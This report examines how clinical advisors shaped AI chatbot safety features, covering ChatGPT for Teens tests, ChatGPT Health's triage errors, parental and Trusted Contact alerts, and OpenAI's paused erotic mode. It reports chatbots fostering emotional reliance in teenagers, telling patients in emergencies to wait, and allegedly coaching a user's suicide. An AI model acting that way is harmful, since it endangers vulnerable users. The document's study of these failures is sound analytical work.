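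Most answers to 168 prompts about friendship and development were practically the same as before. In both rounds, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," when told that friends thought the teenager talked to it too much. Robbie Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, said the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). OpenAI's software had given the October 2025 model 97% for emotional reliance. The new findings don't directly contradict that score, because OpenAI's taxonomy concerns attachments that harm the rest of a person's life, while the institute objects to friendly talk that could lead to such attachments.

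The institute also tested the alerts meant to tell parents about a crisis. Testers created more than a dozen teen accounts, linked each to a parent account, and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. None of the parent accounts received an alert. Testers received four alerts in total for accounts they had used for weeks, one of them three days after the first disclosure.

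OpenAI disputed the results. It told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that testers did much of their work before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. OpenAI's explanation therefore covers only some of the missing alerts, and the institute hasn't published how many accounts were in each group. OpenAI added the waiting time to its help page after seeing a draft of the findings, so parents probably didn't know about it before then.

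OpenAI has a stronger defense on age prediction. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds and wrote that they were 13, but ChatGPT never switched to the teenage version during the seven-day test. OpenAI says its system can take up to two weeks because it uses several signals. Even so, a real 13-year-old would have had weaker protections for those seven days.

The company also said that its own, larger data showed more hotline information reaching under-18 users over the period. This could be true even if the institute's figures are right. A higher total could mean that ChatGPT gave hotlines more readily, or that more teenagers raised the subject. The institute avoided this ambiguity by using the same prompts each time, but those prompts were invented.

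The institute acknowledges that it couldn't separate the effects of the new teenage settings from those of any change in the underlying model. This is a serious problem because OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, in the middle of the second round. The institute also didn't measure how often its raters agreed. Its ties to OpenAI are less of a concern. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), and the two have jointly backed a youth safety measure in California. Such ties would probably soften a verdict, but the institute still asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT.

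### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

Physicians were more involved in ChatGPT Health than in most chatbot products. OpenAI says 260 physicians helped develop it before its launch on 7 January 2026. Less than seven weeks later, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of it in Nature Medicine. It was the first independent safety evaluation of the product, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

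Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers ran each under 16 different conditions, for 960 answers. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, a routine appointment within weeks, an urgent one within 24 to 48 hours, and the emergency department. Three physicians had independently set the right level of care for each case, using guidelines from 56 medical societies, DHInsights reported.

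ChatGPT Health did well with the two middle levels of urgency. But it underestimated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies and overestimated that of 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It recognised textbook emergencies such as a stroke. However, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, or impending respiratory failure to see someone in the next day or two. Sometimes it correctly identified the dangerous finding in its explanation but still told the patient to wait. NDTV (2026) reported that the alerts that should direct suicidal users to help also appeared inconsistently.

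The 960 answers are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because 16 of them came from each case. A few emergencies that ChatGPT Health misjudged every time could account for much of the 52%. Real patients can also add details or ask what to do if they get worse. Still, mistakes in both directions are a bad sign, because a system that was merely cautious would send too many people to hospital but would rarely advise someone with an emergency to stay home.

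These results don't show whether the physicians' work made ChatGPT Health safer, because nobody has tested a version that physicians didn't help with. Without their work, it might have missed more emergencies. The results do show that a good score on a physician-written test guarantees little. OpenAI's fast Instant models have scored about 95 out of 100 since GPT-5.1 on HealthBench Consensus, the part of HealthBench that uses criteria on which several physicians agreed.

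### How current models score

Newer models score somewhat better on medical questions. The table shows results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adjusted so that a model can't gain points just by writing longer answers.

| Test (out of 100) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
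| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

Most of the progress is on HealthBench Professional, the test based on clinicians' own work. OpenAI thinks the original HealthBench is close to the point where the remaining differences in scores are noise. Scores have therefore changed least for people who ask ChatGPT about their own symptoms, such as whether their chest pain can wait.

Progress on self-harm has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that four successive Instant models scored 84%, 94%, 88% and 88% on the same test. The last model did about as well as its predecessor in longer mental health conversations. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi also saw no improvement in the larger GPT-5.5 model's mental health scores, and pointed out that these tests check only whether an answer broke OpenAI's policy.

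Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and in all six areas of a separate test for users under 18. The mental health tests are more realistic than the one from October 2025 because they now use simulated users who react to what the model writes, and the score counts every answer in the conversation instead of just the last one. But because the test changed and OpenAI advises against comparing results across its reports, nobody can tell from the published scores whether Astra handles a person with delusions better than the model that scored 92% a year earlier.

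## Which product features can be traced to advisors?

A new button or alert should be easier to trace to an advisor than a change in a model's answers, because it has a launch date and does one specific thing. OpenAI, Meta and Google have credited experts with at least five such features since September 2025. The evidence for all five is company attribution, the weakest grade, because no public record shows both what the experts recommended and what the company decided as a result. Some credits reveal more about the advice than others.

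| Feature | Date | Advice, according to the company | What users got | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's parental controls | 29 September 2025 | Which controls to build first; the tone of alerts | Settings for a linked teenager's account; alerts about possible self-harm | Company attribution, fairly specific |
| Gemini's "Help is available" panel | 7 April 2026 | None described | One-touch access to a crisis hotline | Company attribution, vague |
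| Meta's topic view | April 2026 | "Valuable input" | A list of the subjects a teenager raised with Meta AI | Company attribution, vague |
| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | 7 May 2026 | General guidance | An alert to a friend or relative whom the user has chosen | Company attribution, vague |
| ChatGPT's safety summaries | 14 May 2026 | When to write a note, how much earlier context matters and for how long | More careful answers after earlier signs of danger | Company attribution, the most specific |

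### Parental controls and the tone of alerts

At launch, ChatGPT's parental controls let parents set quiet hours, when their teenager can't use the chatbot. Parents could also switch off voice mode, memory, image generation and the use of the teenager's chats for training, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). Future members of the expert council had helped to decide which controls came first, but OpenAI hasn't published their ranking, so it's unclear how much they changed. They may have affected how much teenagers use ChatGPT by moving quiet hours to the top of the list, or they may have only swapped two items on a list that staff had nearly finished.

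The alerts start with software that looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm. A small team then reviews the case, and if it sees acute distress, the parents get an email, a text message and a phone notification unless they have opted out. They can't read the chats. Lauren Jonas, who leads OpenAI's work on young people, said the alerts should tell parents enough to start a conversation while respecting the teenager's privacy, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025) reported.

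Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI wrote that its advisors' feedback had shaped the tone of these messages to make them feel caring and respectful to teenagers and their families. This is believable, since it's natural to ask a psychologist about tone. But OpenAI hasn't published a draft from before the feedback, so outsiders can't see what the advisors changed.

OpenAI's decision to offer parental controls at all had likely causes other than its advisors. The company announced the controls a week after the Raine family sued, according to KFF Health News' *OpenAI Will Offer Parental Controls After California Teen’s Suicide*. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company also blamed for teenagers' suicides, had introduced similar controls in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI's launch post thanked Common Sense Media and the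 attorneys general of California and Delaware by name, but referred to mental health experts only in general terms. Because attorneys general can sue a company, it has a stronger reason to follow their suggestions than those of a psychologist.

In early September, OpenAI wrote that the council would help design "future iterations of parental controls", which suggests that staff had already planned much of the first version. OpenAI doesn't claim that the council came up with the idea. The advisors probably influenced details of a feature that the company was going to build anyway.

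Ryan McBain, a RAND Corporation researcher who has tested how chatbots answer questions about suicide, welcomed the controls but called them "incremental steps", DRG News (2025) reported. He wanted independent safety benchmarks, clinical testing and enforceable standards. A caring tone doesn't help if the alert never arrives, a problem that clinical testing might have caught before launch.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests using a child's account linked to a parent's inbox. Conversations about physical harm triggered alerts only some of the time, and those about fraud, hate speech, malware and privacy violations triggered none. OpenAI had promised alerts only about possible self-harm, so the lack of alerts about fraud isn't a fault. The intermittent alerts about physical harm are more worrying, although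 that category may cover more than self-harm.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported missing alerts, which suggests that the problem persisted into autumn 2026, even allowing for the accounts that had not finished linking. By then OpenAI had full-time employees reviewing all flagged content and aimed to alert parents within an hour, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. In July it had also begun to alert parents when a teenager broke its rules on violent threats.

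### How Trusted Contact works

Trusted Contact extends the idea of parental alerts to adults, who choose for themselves whether to use it and whom ChatGPT should notify. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the help page OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe four steps:

1. The user chooses one adult, such as a sister or a close friend. ChatGPT sends her an invitation that explains the role, and she has a week to accept it.
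2. If software later detects talk of suicide that may indicate a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to approach her directly.
3. Trained reviewers assess the conversation. OpenAI tries to complete this step in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers think the situation may be serious, the contact gets a short message asking her to check in. The message gives the general reason but includes nothing from the chat.

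ChatGPT warns the user before any reviewer sees the conversation for this purpose, so the user can call the sister before OpenAI writes to her.

Parts of Trusted Contact's design closely resemble clinical practice. Therapists often help a suicidal patient write a safety plan, which Saltz and Leibowicz say lists warning signs, ways of coping, supportive people, emergency contacts and steps to make suicide methods harder to reach. Trusted Contact uses one element of such a plan, a person chosen in advance. OpenAI's sample message also tells the contact that she isn't responsible for keeping the user safe or acting as a counsellor. A psychologist could easily have suggested that line, since a friend who feels solely responsible may panic or avoid the conversation.

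Asking a friend to check in also makes sense because suicide is hard to predict. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. So even if reviewers identified high-risk users perfectly, most alerts would concern people who would have survived without one. An unneeded police visit can do a lot of harm, while a call from a friend does little. Some people also hide suicidal thoughts because they fear forced hospitalisation.

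OpenAI credits its physician network, its expert council and the American Psychological Association for their help with the trusted-contact feature, but it doesn't separate their contributions or describe any recommendation. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI's mental health roadmap* reported that OpenAI's plan of 2 September 2025 already included connections to trusted contacts. The formal council first met in October, so as a body it can't have originated the idea, though a future member could have suggested it privately. The feature launched eight months after the plan, which left plenty of time for advice on how it should work.

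The launch post says that ChatGPT looks for serious talk of self-harm, while the later help page says suicide. The difference could reflect clinical advice. Clinicians distinguish between the two because many people who injure themselves do it to relieve emotional pain and don't want to die. A user who describes cutting herself for that reason might qualify for an alert under the launch wording but not under the help page's. OpenAI may have narrowed the trigger after a clinician objected, or someone may have just reworded the help page. A dated note explaining the change would settle the question, and could make this a documented case of clinical influence.

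### How safety summaries work

OpenAI gives much more detail about the advice it took on safety summaries, the notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT on Monday that she is thinking of ending her life, then opens a new conversation on Thursday and asks how much of her prescribed medicine is too much. Many people ask this for ordinary reasons, so a model given only Thursday's message would probably just answer.

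With the new system, a model trained for safety reasoning can write a short factual note about Monday's conversation. Because the note bears on a serious safety concern, ChatGPT can use it on Thursday to hold back the risky detail and guide her towards help. OpenAI says it doesn't use these notes to personalise ordinary chats. It keeps them for a limited time but hasn't published how long.

The clinicians who advised on the notes included specialists in forensic psychology and suicide prevention. Engineers would struggle to decide alone how long a note should count, because there are clinical reasons for both a long and a short period. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, past suicide attempts and self-injury are the strongest predictors of later suicide, which is a reason to keep a note for a long time. But people also move towards a crisis and back, sometimes within one conversation. If the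 note lasts too long, someone who recovered months ago may get a guarded answer to a question about headache pills.

The clinicians might have recommended a week and OpenAI might have chosen a month, and the announcement would read the same.

OpenAI's internal tests don't fill this gap. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. Those gains presumably came from training changes OpenAI made at the same time, since the notes summarise earlier conversations and these tests had none. In tests across several conversations, where the notes matter most, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm.

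OpenAI also scored the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in later conversations.

### Meta's topic view and Gemini's crisis panel

Meta's topic view shows parents who supervise a teenager's account which topics the teenager has asked Meta AI about in the past seven days. A parent can tap a topic such as "Health and Wellbeing" to see whether the questions concerned fitness, physical health or mental health. The topic appears even if Meta AI refused to answer. The parent can't tell from the view whether the teenager was nervous about an exam or thinking of suicide. Meta was developing separate alerts for suicide and self-harm when it launched the topic view, and announced them in July 2026,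 according to The Next Web.

Meta credits its AI Wellbeing Expert Council with "valuable input" into the topic view, which could mean anything from a redesign to a few comments. The company had announced the feature the previous October, six months before it introduced the council. But many members came from Meta's older panels, so some may have advised on the plan from the start.

In the same announcement, Meta credits another group much more clearly. It says it worked with the Cyberbullying Research Center on questions that parents can use to talk to teenagers about AI, each with an explanation of its purpose. The only evidence is still Meta's own statement, but it names an organisation and identifies a text that anyone can read.

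Google's credit to advisors for Gemini's crisis panel is the least detailed of the five. Jones Bell and Richardson wrote that Google had developed the redesigned panel "with clinical experts" but didn't name them or describe their advice. Some clinical involvement is very likely, given Jones Bell's job at Google.

The update came a month after the family of a 36-year-old Florida man sued Google. According to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*, they alleged that his use of Gemini had descended into violent missions and that the chatbot had coached his suicide. Google said at the time that Gemini had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline, and it promised to improve its safeguards. If Google is right about the referrals, an easier way to reach a hotline addresses only a small part of the complaint. The April announcement also said that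 Google had trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs, which is closer to what the family alleged.

The timing makes the lawsuit a plausible reason for the update, or at least for announcing it in April. But a month is a short time to design, test and launch a crisis panel, so Google may have started earlier.

In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz summarised Google's approach as sending users at risk to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. They argue that a chatbot that shows a phone number and stops talking isn't necessarily giving adequate support. Since April, the hotline option has stayed on screen while the conversation continues, which looks like something a clinician would ask for. This still falls short of what clinicians call a warm handoff, in which a provider connects the patient directly to the next source of care. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which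 warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety.

KQED also spoke to two outside experts who were sceptical about how companies use clinical knowledge. Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who directs the bioethics program at Santa Clara University, wanted proof that developers follow clinically validated guidelines. Jennifer King, a privacy and data policy fellow at Stanford, said people who study these problems are often "not part of the process". Neither was describing how this panel was developed, but Google could answer both by naming its experts.

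### What the advisors themselves say

Two named advisors comment on Trusted Contact, both in OpenAI's launch post. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, says that choosing a trusted person in advance can make it easier to reach out for support, as long as people keep their choice and autonomy. De Choudhury, of OpenAI's council, writes that she is "encouraged" by the feature. Neither describes a meeting, a recommendation or a disagreement, so their comments are good evidence that they approve of the feature but not that they changed it.

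Endorsements at launch also come before outsiders have had time to test the product. When OpenAI introduced parental controls, its post quoted Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who called them "a good starting point" and warned that they were only one part of keeping teenagers safe. A year later, his organisation's testers reported the missing alerts. Torney had never vouched for the alerts' reliability, but a parent who read the launch post could easily have thought he had.

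The announcements of these five features don't mention any suggestions that the company rejected. Real consultations nearly always produce rejected suggestions, so the companies are probably leaving them out. A newspaper revealed the best-known case of unwelcome advice, the council's objection to adult mode.

None of the five features includes the follow-up message that the Jed Foundation requested in an open letter. Trusted Contact leaves that kind of follow-up to the friend. The foundation made its request as an outsider, so this doesn't count as rejected advice from an advisor.

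Some advice may leave no trace even if a company follows it. In March 2026 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, held a workshop at OpenAI's New York offices to accompany Saltz and Leibowicz's primer. The more than 50 participants could use what they heard but could not attribute it to anyone without consent. This rule helps people speak frankly, but it also means that a product manager could build a clinician's idea and the clinician might never get public credit.

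### Is the advice mostly about wording and add-ons?

Most of the traceable advice concerns wording or protections added around the chatbot. The psychologists commented on the tone of parental alerts, while Trusted Contact, Meta's topic view and Gemini's panel all involve someone outside the conversation. Safety summaries are a partial exception because they are a form of memory, although OpenAI keeps them separate from the memory that personalises ChatGPT. Quiet hours limit use only if a parent sets them.

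Critics want bigger changes. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that a chatbot's memory can sustain delusions across conversations and deepen a user's dependence on it. They also point out that a company's wish to keep people talking, or to be liked by them, can conflict with safety. A company can change an alert's wording at almost no cost, but following advice about engagement could lose it users and, as the opinion article in Psychiatric Times argued, profit.

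The evidence can't show whether companies follow clinicians only when the advice is easy to adopt, because nearly all of it comes from what the companies chose to announce. A company can easily show a panel with a hotline button in a screenshot. But if it said that clinicians had made its chatbot less engaging, it would imply that the chatbot had been too engaging before, and lawyers for a bereaved family would certainly quote the statement. OpenAI previewed Trusted Contact in the same post as an update on the mental health lawsuits against it, so it knew that lawyers would be among the readers. Saltz and Leibowicz, who consulted people at the leading labs, also found that legal worries and competition limit what the labs share.

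Companies have changed some features that affect engagement and chatbot personality. Google tries to stop Gemini from simulating intimacy with minors. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it added a reminder to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours and strengthened protections against the chatbot expressing personal feelings towards users. OpenAI also barred the chatbot from developing personal connections with teenagers or suggesting that it is conscious, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*.

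These changes closely match the concerns of Neugnot-Cerioli, a member of OpenAI's council, and she may have influenced them. But product teams were asking about the same settings before her project began, and a resemblance between an expert's paper and a product is weaker evidence of influence than even a company's thanks to an advisor. If her advice did shape these changes, advisors have done more than the five credited features show, and their most important advice may be the hardest to trace.

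## Did OpenAI's council stop the erotic mode of ChatGPT?

OpenAI's expert council unanimously opposed adult mode in January 2026, and in late March the company paused the plan without cancelling it or setting a release date. The council's objections may have contributed to the pause, but OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months after hearing them and had several other reasons to stop.

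### From the announcement to the hold

OpenAI began to loosen its rules on sexual content before it had a council. In February 2025, it changed the Model Spec to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts, part of a move away from what it called "AI paternalism" (Nolan, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, 2025).

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would soon allow more, "like erotica for verified adults", according to Futurism. The launch was due in December. OpenAI had introduced its council hours earlier, and Altman hadn't warned his staff about the post, which caused frustration inside the company, The Decoder reported.

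The council had met OpenAI's teams in person for the first time the week before, so staff could have asked its members about erotica. Nobody has said publicly whether they did. If Altman's post surprised many employees and executives, as Futurism reports, most of the people at that meeting probably couldn't have raised the subject.

OpenAI first delayed adult mode from December to the first quarter of 2026. In December, Altman sent a "code red" memo telling teams to concentrate on the core ChatGPT experience through that quarter, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*. This delay came before the January meeting, so the meeting can't have caused it.

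In January OpenAI briefed the council on its plan for adult mode, and the members objected. At around the same time the company dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that she had told colleagues that she opposed adult mode and that OpenAI wasn't doing enough to keep adult content away from teenagers. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", and said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

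The Wall Street Journal reported the executive's dismissal in February. According to TechSpot, the same article reported that the council had asked OpenAI to reconsider the release. The council's opposition was therefore public before OpenAI next delayed the release, though few readers would have noticed it in an article about a firing.

That delay came in early March. OpenAI still wanted to release the feature, but this time it gave no new date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users right now", including the model's intelligence and personality, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*.

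OpenAI still wanted to release adult mode in mid-March, when the Wall Street Journal published a much fuller account of the January meeting. An OpenAI spokesperson said the mode would produce smut rather than pornography and wouldn't generate explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

Less than two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. Reuters' *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says* (2026) dates that report to Thursday 26 March, while other outlets put it a day earlier. OpenAI confirmed to the newspaper that the feature was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026), and said it would do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding about the product. Several outlets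 ran headlines saying that OpenAI had dropped adult mode, although the company had confirmed only a pause.

Adult mode had not returned by September 2026. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in a Brazilian newspaper, said that the mode was postponed but not cancelled and that ChatGPT was still likely to refuse explicit requests. The article quotes no new statement from OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of the company's plans. It is better evidence that the mode had not launched, because a launch to hundreds of millions of people would have been hard to miss.

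OpenAI has tightened the limits on explicit sexual content for users it identifies as 13 to 17, as Elgan noted in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026). Separating teenagers from adults could make it easier to loosen the limits for adults later, if the software sorts users correctly.

### What happened in January

The public account of the January meeting comes from the Wall Street Journal, and the outlets that summarised its article disagree on two points.

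Press summaries agree that every member of the council opposed the erotic mode, but they don't establish that the council held a vote. The Decoder, which gives the fullest summary, opens by reporting a unanimous vote, but its account of the meeting says only that the members "unanimously pushed back". Engadget reports that all eight members gave the same warning, and Sherwood News describes them as "furious" and unanimous.

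A vote wouldn't have bound OpenAI, but it would have made the strength of the opposition easier to judge, because each member would have had to take a position. Even so, the opposition is harder to dismiss because OpenAI chose the council's members itself.

The summaries also differ on what OpenAI had told the council beforehand. Sherwood News writes that the members objected after they learned of the decision in January. The Decoder writes that OpenAI had already told them it planned to go ahead despite their concerns. The members must have known of the plan before January, because Altman had announced it publicly in October. Perhaps they raised concerns in the autumn, OpenAI told them it would proceed anyway, and they objected again, more forcefully, when it updated them at the January meeting. Or OpenAI may have announced its decision to proceed at that meeting.

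In either case, OpenAI seems to have decided before the members unanimously objected, which left them in a weaker position than if they had been advising on an open decision. The company may have consulted individual members earlier, as it did on parental controls, but that does not appear in any of the summaries.

### The council's objections and OpenAI's defence

The members' first argument was that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. One member pointed to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", a phrase that echoes the Raine family's lawsuit. By late March, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*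 (2026).

The member presumably meant that sexual conversations would deepen an attachment that can already be dangerous. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a lover may confide in it before anyone else, and a harmful answer during a crisis could then do more damage. This prediction is plausible, but the deaths in the lawsuits happened without an adult mode, so they aren't evidence of how much one would add to the risk.

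OpenAI's employees had similar worries, including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real social and romantic relationships, according to The Decoder. The council's second argument was that minors would find a way to use the erotic mode.

Altman had defended the plan in October, the day after he announced it. "We are not the elected moral police of the world," he wrote. Fortune (2025) reported that he compared adult mode to R-rated films, which adults may watch while cinemas take precautions to protect children. He argued that letting people use AI as they want is an important part of OpenAI's mission. He said ChatGPT would still refuse content that harms others and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently, and that OpenAI would put safety ahead of freedom for teenagers.

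There is a serious case for letting adults use an erotic mode. Adults can buy erotic novels without passing a psychological assessment, and most of them come to no harm. Refusing them the mode also protects them less than it seems to, because they can go elsewhere. Nolan mentions Replika, a companion app, and Ani, a highly sexualised character in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A user who leaves ChatGPT for one of these may get weaker protection.

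OpenAI also had a commercial reason to offer erotica. According to The Decoder, Altman suggested that it would increase growth and revenue. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that the company had probably seen "a strong demand signal from users". The prospect of revenue is a reason to examine the company's judgement of the risks more closely, though a profitable product can also be defensible.

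The comparison with films is a better reply to the council's second argument than to its first. Unlike a film, which ends after two hours and is the same for every viewer, ChatGPT can remember a user's divorce and bring it up tenderly the next evening. The comparison fits a single erotic story written on request much better than a months-long affair with a chatbot. OpenAI could have allowed such stories but barred such affairs, which would have preserved much of adults' freedom and met much of the objection about dependence. It is unknown whether the council discussed this compromise.

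To address dependence, OpenAI said it was training its models to discourage exclusive attachment and to encourage users to keep up their relationships with people, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*. It also planned to study the long-term effects. These safeguards are sensible, but the first would be awkward to build because the same model would have to play a convincing lover and keep reminding the user to maintain human relationships.

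### How many minors could have got in?

OpenAI uses software to estimate from people's behaviour on ChatGPT whether they are over 18. At one point this software took about 12% of minors for adults, the Wall Street Journal reported. About 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so the sum is short:

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million

On these figures, about 12 million minors a week could have counted as adults. Most would be the same teenagers each week, so the total wouldn't grow by 12 million every week.

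The number who would have had erotic chats is much harder to estimate. Altman had promised erotica for verified adults, and Business Today reported that users would probably have to verify that they were over 18. A 15-year-old whom the software mistook for an adult might still have had to pass a second check. The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that this check stops nine out of ten.

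| Share of minors taken for adults | Minors misclassified, out of 100 million | Left after a check that stops nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12 million | 1.2 million |
| 5% | 5 million | 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 million | 100,000 |

Many of the remaining teenagers wouldn't be interested, which lowers the number further. But the estimate may also leave some out. If OpenAI measured the 12% error rate on ordinary use, the teenagers in it had little reason to pretend to be older. If ChatGPT offered erotica, some would try to sound like adults, and others would borrow an older brother's account. The council had these minors in mind when it warned that minors would get round the protections, and an error rate from ordinary use is a poor guide to how many would succeed.

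The rate probably also varies with age. A 17-year-old writes more like an adult than a 13-year-old does, so the mistakes may have mostly involved older teenagers. That would make the 12 million figure somewhat less alarming, but OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown by age.

By late March, reports on the Financial Times article put the error rate at about 10% or slightly more. This may be a different measurement from the earlier figure rather than an improvement on it, and both could have been correct on the same day. The Next Web takes the new rate to mean that the software could misclassify one in ten users of any age, which would be 90 million of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users. If 12 million of those errors were minors taken for adults, the other 78 million would be adults taken for minors, just under 10% of the roughly 800 million adults.

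OpenAI replied that its software performed in line with industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Both statements may well be true, but an error rate that is normal for the industry puts far more children at risk on ChatGPT than on an app with 50,000 users.

The company can reduce the number of minors who get past its age check by treating every user whose age is in doubt as a minor. It told Nolan in October that it would do this and let adults prove their age. More adults then have to prove their age to use the ordinary version of ChatGPT. It is unclear whether the 12% already reflected this cautious setting.

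Even at a 1% error rate, a million minors would pass for adults, so the council was almost certainly right that some would get access to the erotic mode. Its real disagreement with OpenAI was over how many would be too many. Psychologists have no special authority on that question, although they may know more than engineers about how explicit chats affect a 14-year-old.

### What else could have stopped it?

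Like the council, Beiermeister opposed the erotic mode, and some employees doubted that an erotic chatbot fitted OpenAI's mission of making AI that benefits humanity. A former senior employee said the plan had contributed to their decision to leave. "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family," this person told the Financial Times, according to Business Today.

Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web. At the time, OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing, and Grok users had recently caused an international scandal by generating fake sexual images of real people, including children. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. This is its interpretation, since the two people described what investors thought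 and not how OpenAI reached its decision.

Engineers also struggled to make OpenAI's models reliably write sexual content, which the company had trained them to avoid. When engineers trained the models on data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. OpenAI also needed to block non-consensual scenes and anything involving children. Problems like these can delay a launch even if every advisor supports it.

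OpenAI also wanted to concentrate on fewer products. In the same week that it put adult mode on hold, it announced that it would close Sora, its video generator. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that the company wanted to focus on productivity tools such as coding assistants and give up "side quests", including Sora and adult mode. An Axios analysis, summarised in CSET's *What OpenAI’s erotica retreat really means* (2026), also treats the retreat as part of a move towards business tools.

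OpenAI gave up Sora that week without any reported revolt by the council, so a change of business strategy was evidently enough to end a consumer product. But Sora used an enormous amount of computing power for the revenue it brought in. Text takes much less computing power to generate than video, so suspending adult mode would have saved OpenAI less, and the change of strategy explains that suspension less well.

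The table lists these causes alongside OpenAI's own explanations. For early March, it includes The Decoder's report that the company also acknowledged internal concerns and technical challenges.

| Possible cause | Earliest reported sign | OpenAI's explanations in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The council's objection | By January 2026 | Not mentioned by name |
| Staff objections | Beiermeister's, by January 2026 | Early March, as internal concerns |
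| Investors' doubts | Reported in March 2026 | Not mentioned |
| Training difficulties | Reported in March 2026 | Early March, as technical challenges |
| Priority for other products | "Code red" memo, December 2025 | Early and late March |
| Errors in age prediction | Reported in March 2026 | Accuracy defended, not given as a reason |
| Too little research on attachment | Study planned by mid-March 2026 | Late March |

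Several of these causes overlap. An investor who worried about reputation was probably thinking of children getting access, and that risk depended on the error rate. The wish to focus on other products may also have been a polite way of describing the other causes, because a company would rather announce a change in priorities than say that its chatbot keeps writing about incest.

### Was the council decisive?

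The record suggests that the council was not decisive. If it had been, OpenAI should have changed course soon after the January meeting, but it went on developing adult mode and said twice in March that it still intended to release it. Someone involved in the decision should also have cited the council's objection. The other obstacles should look too small to have stopped the plan without that objection, but they were large.

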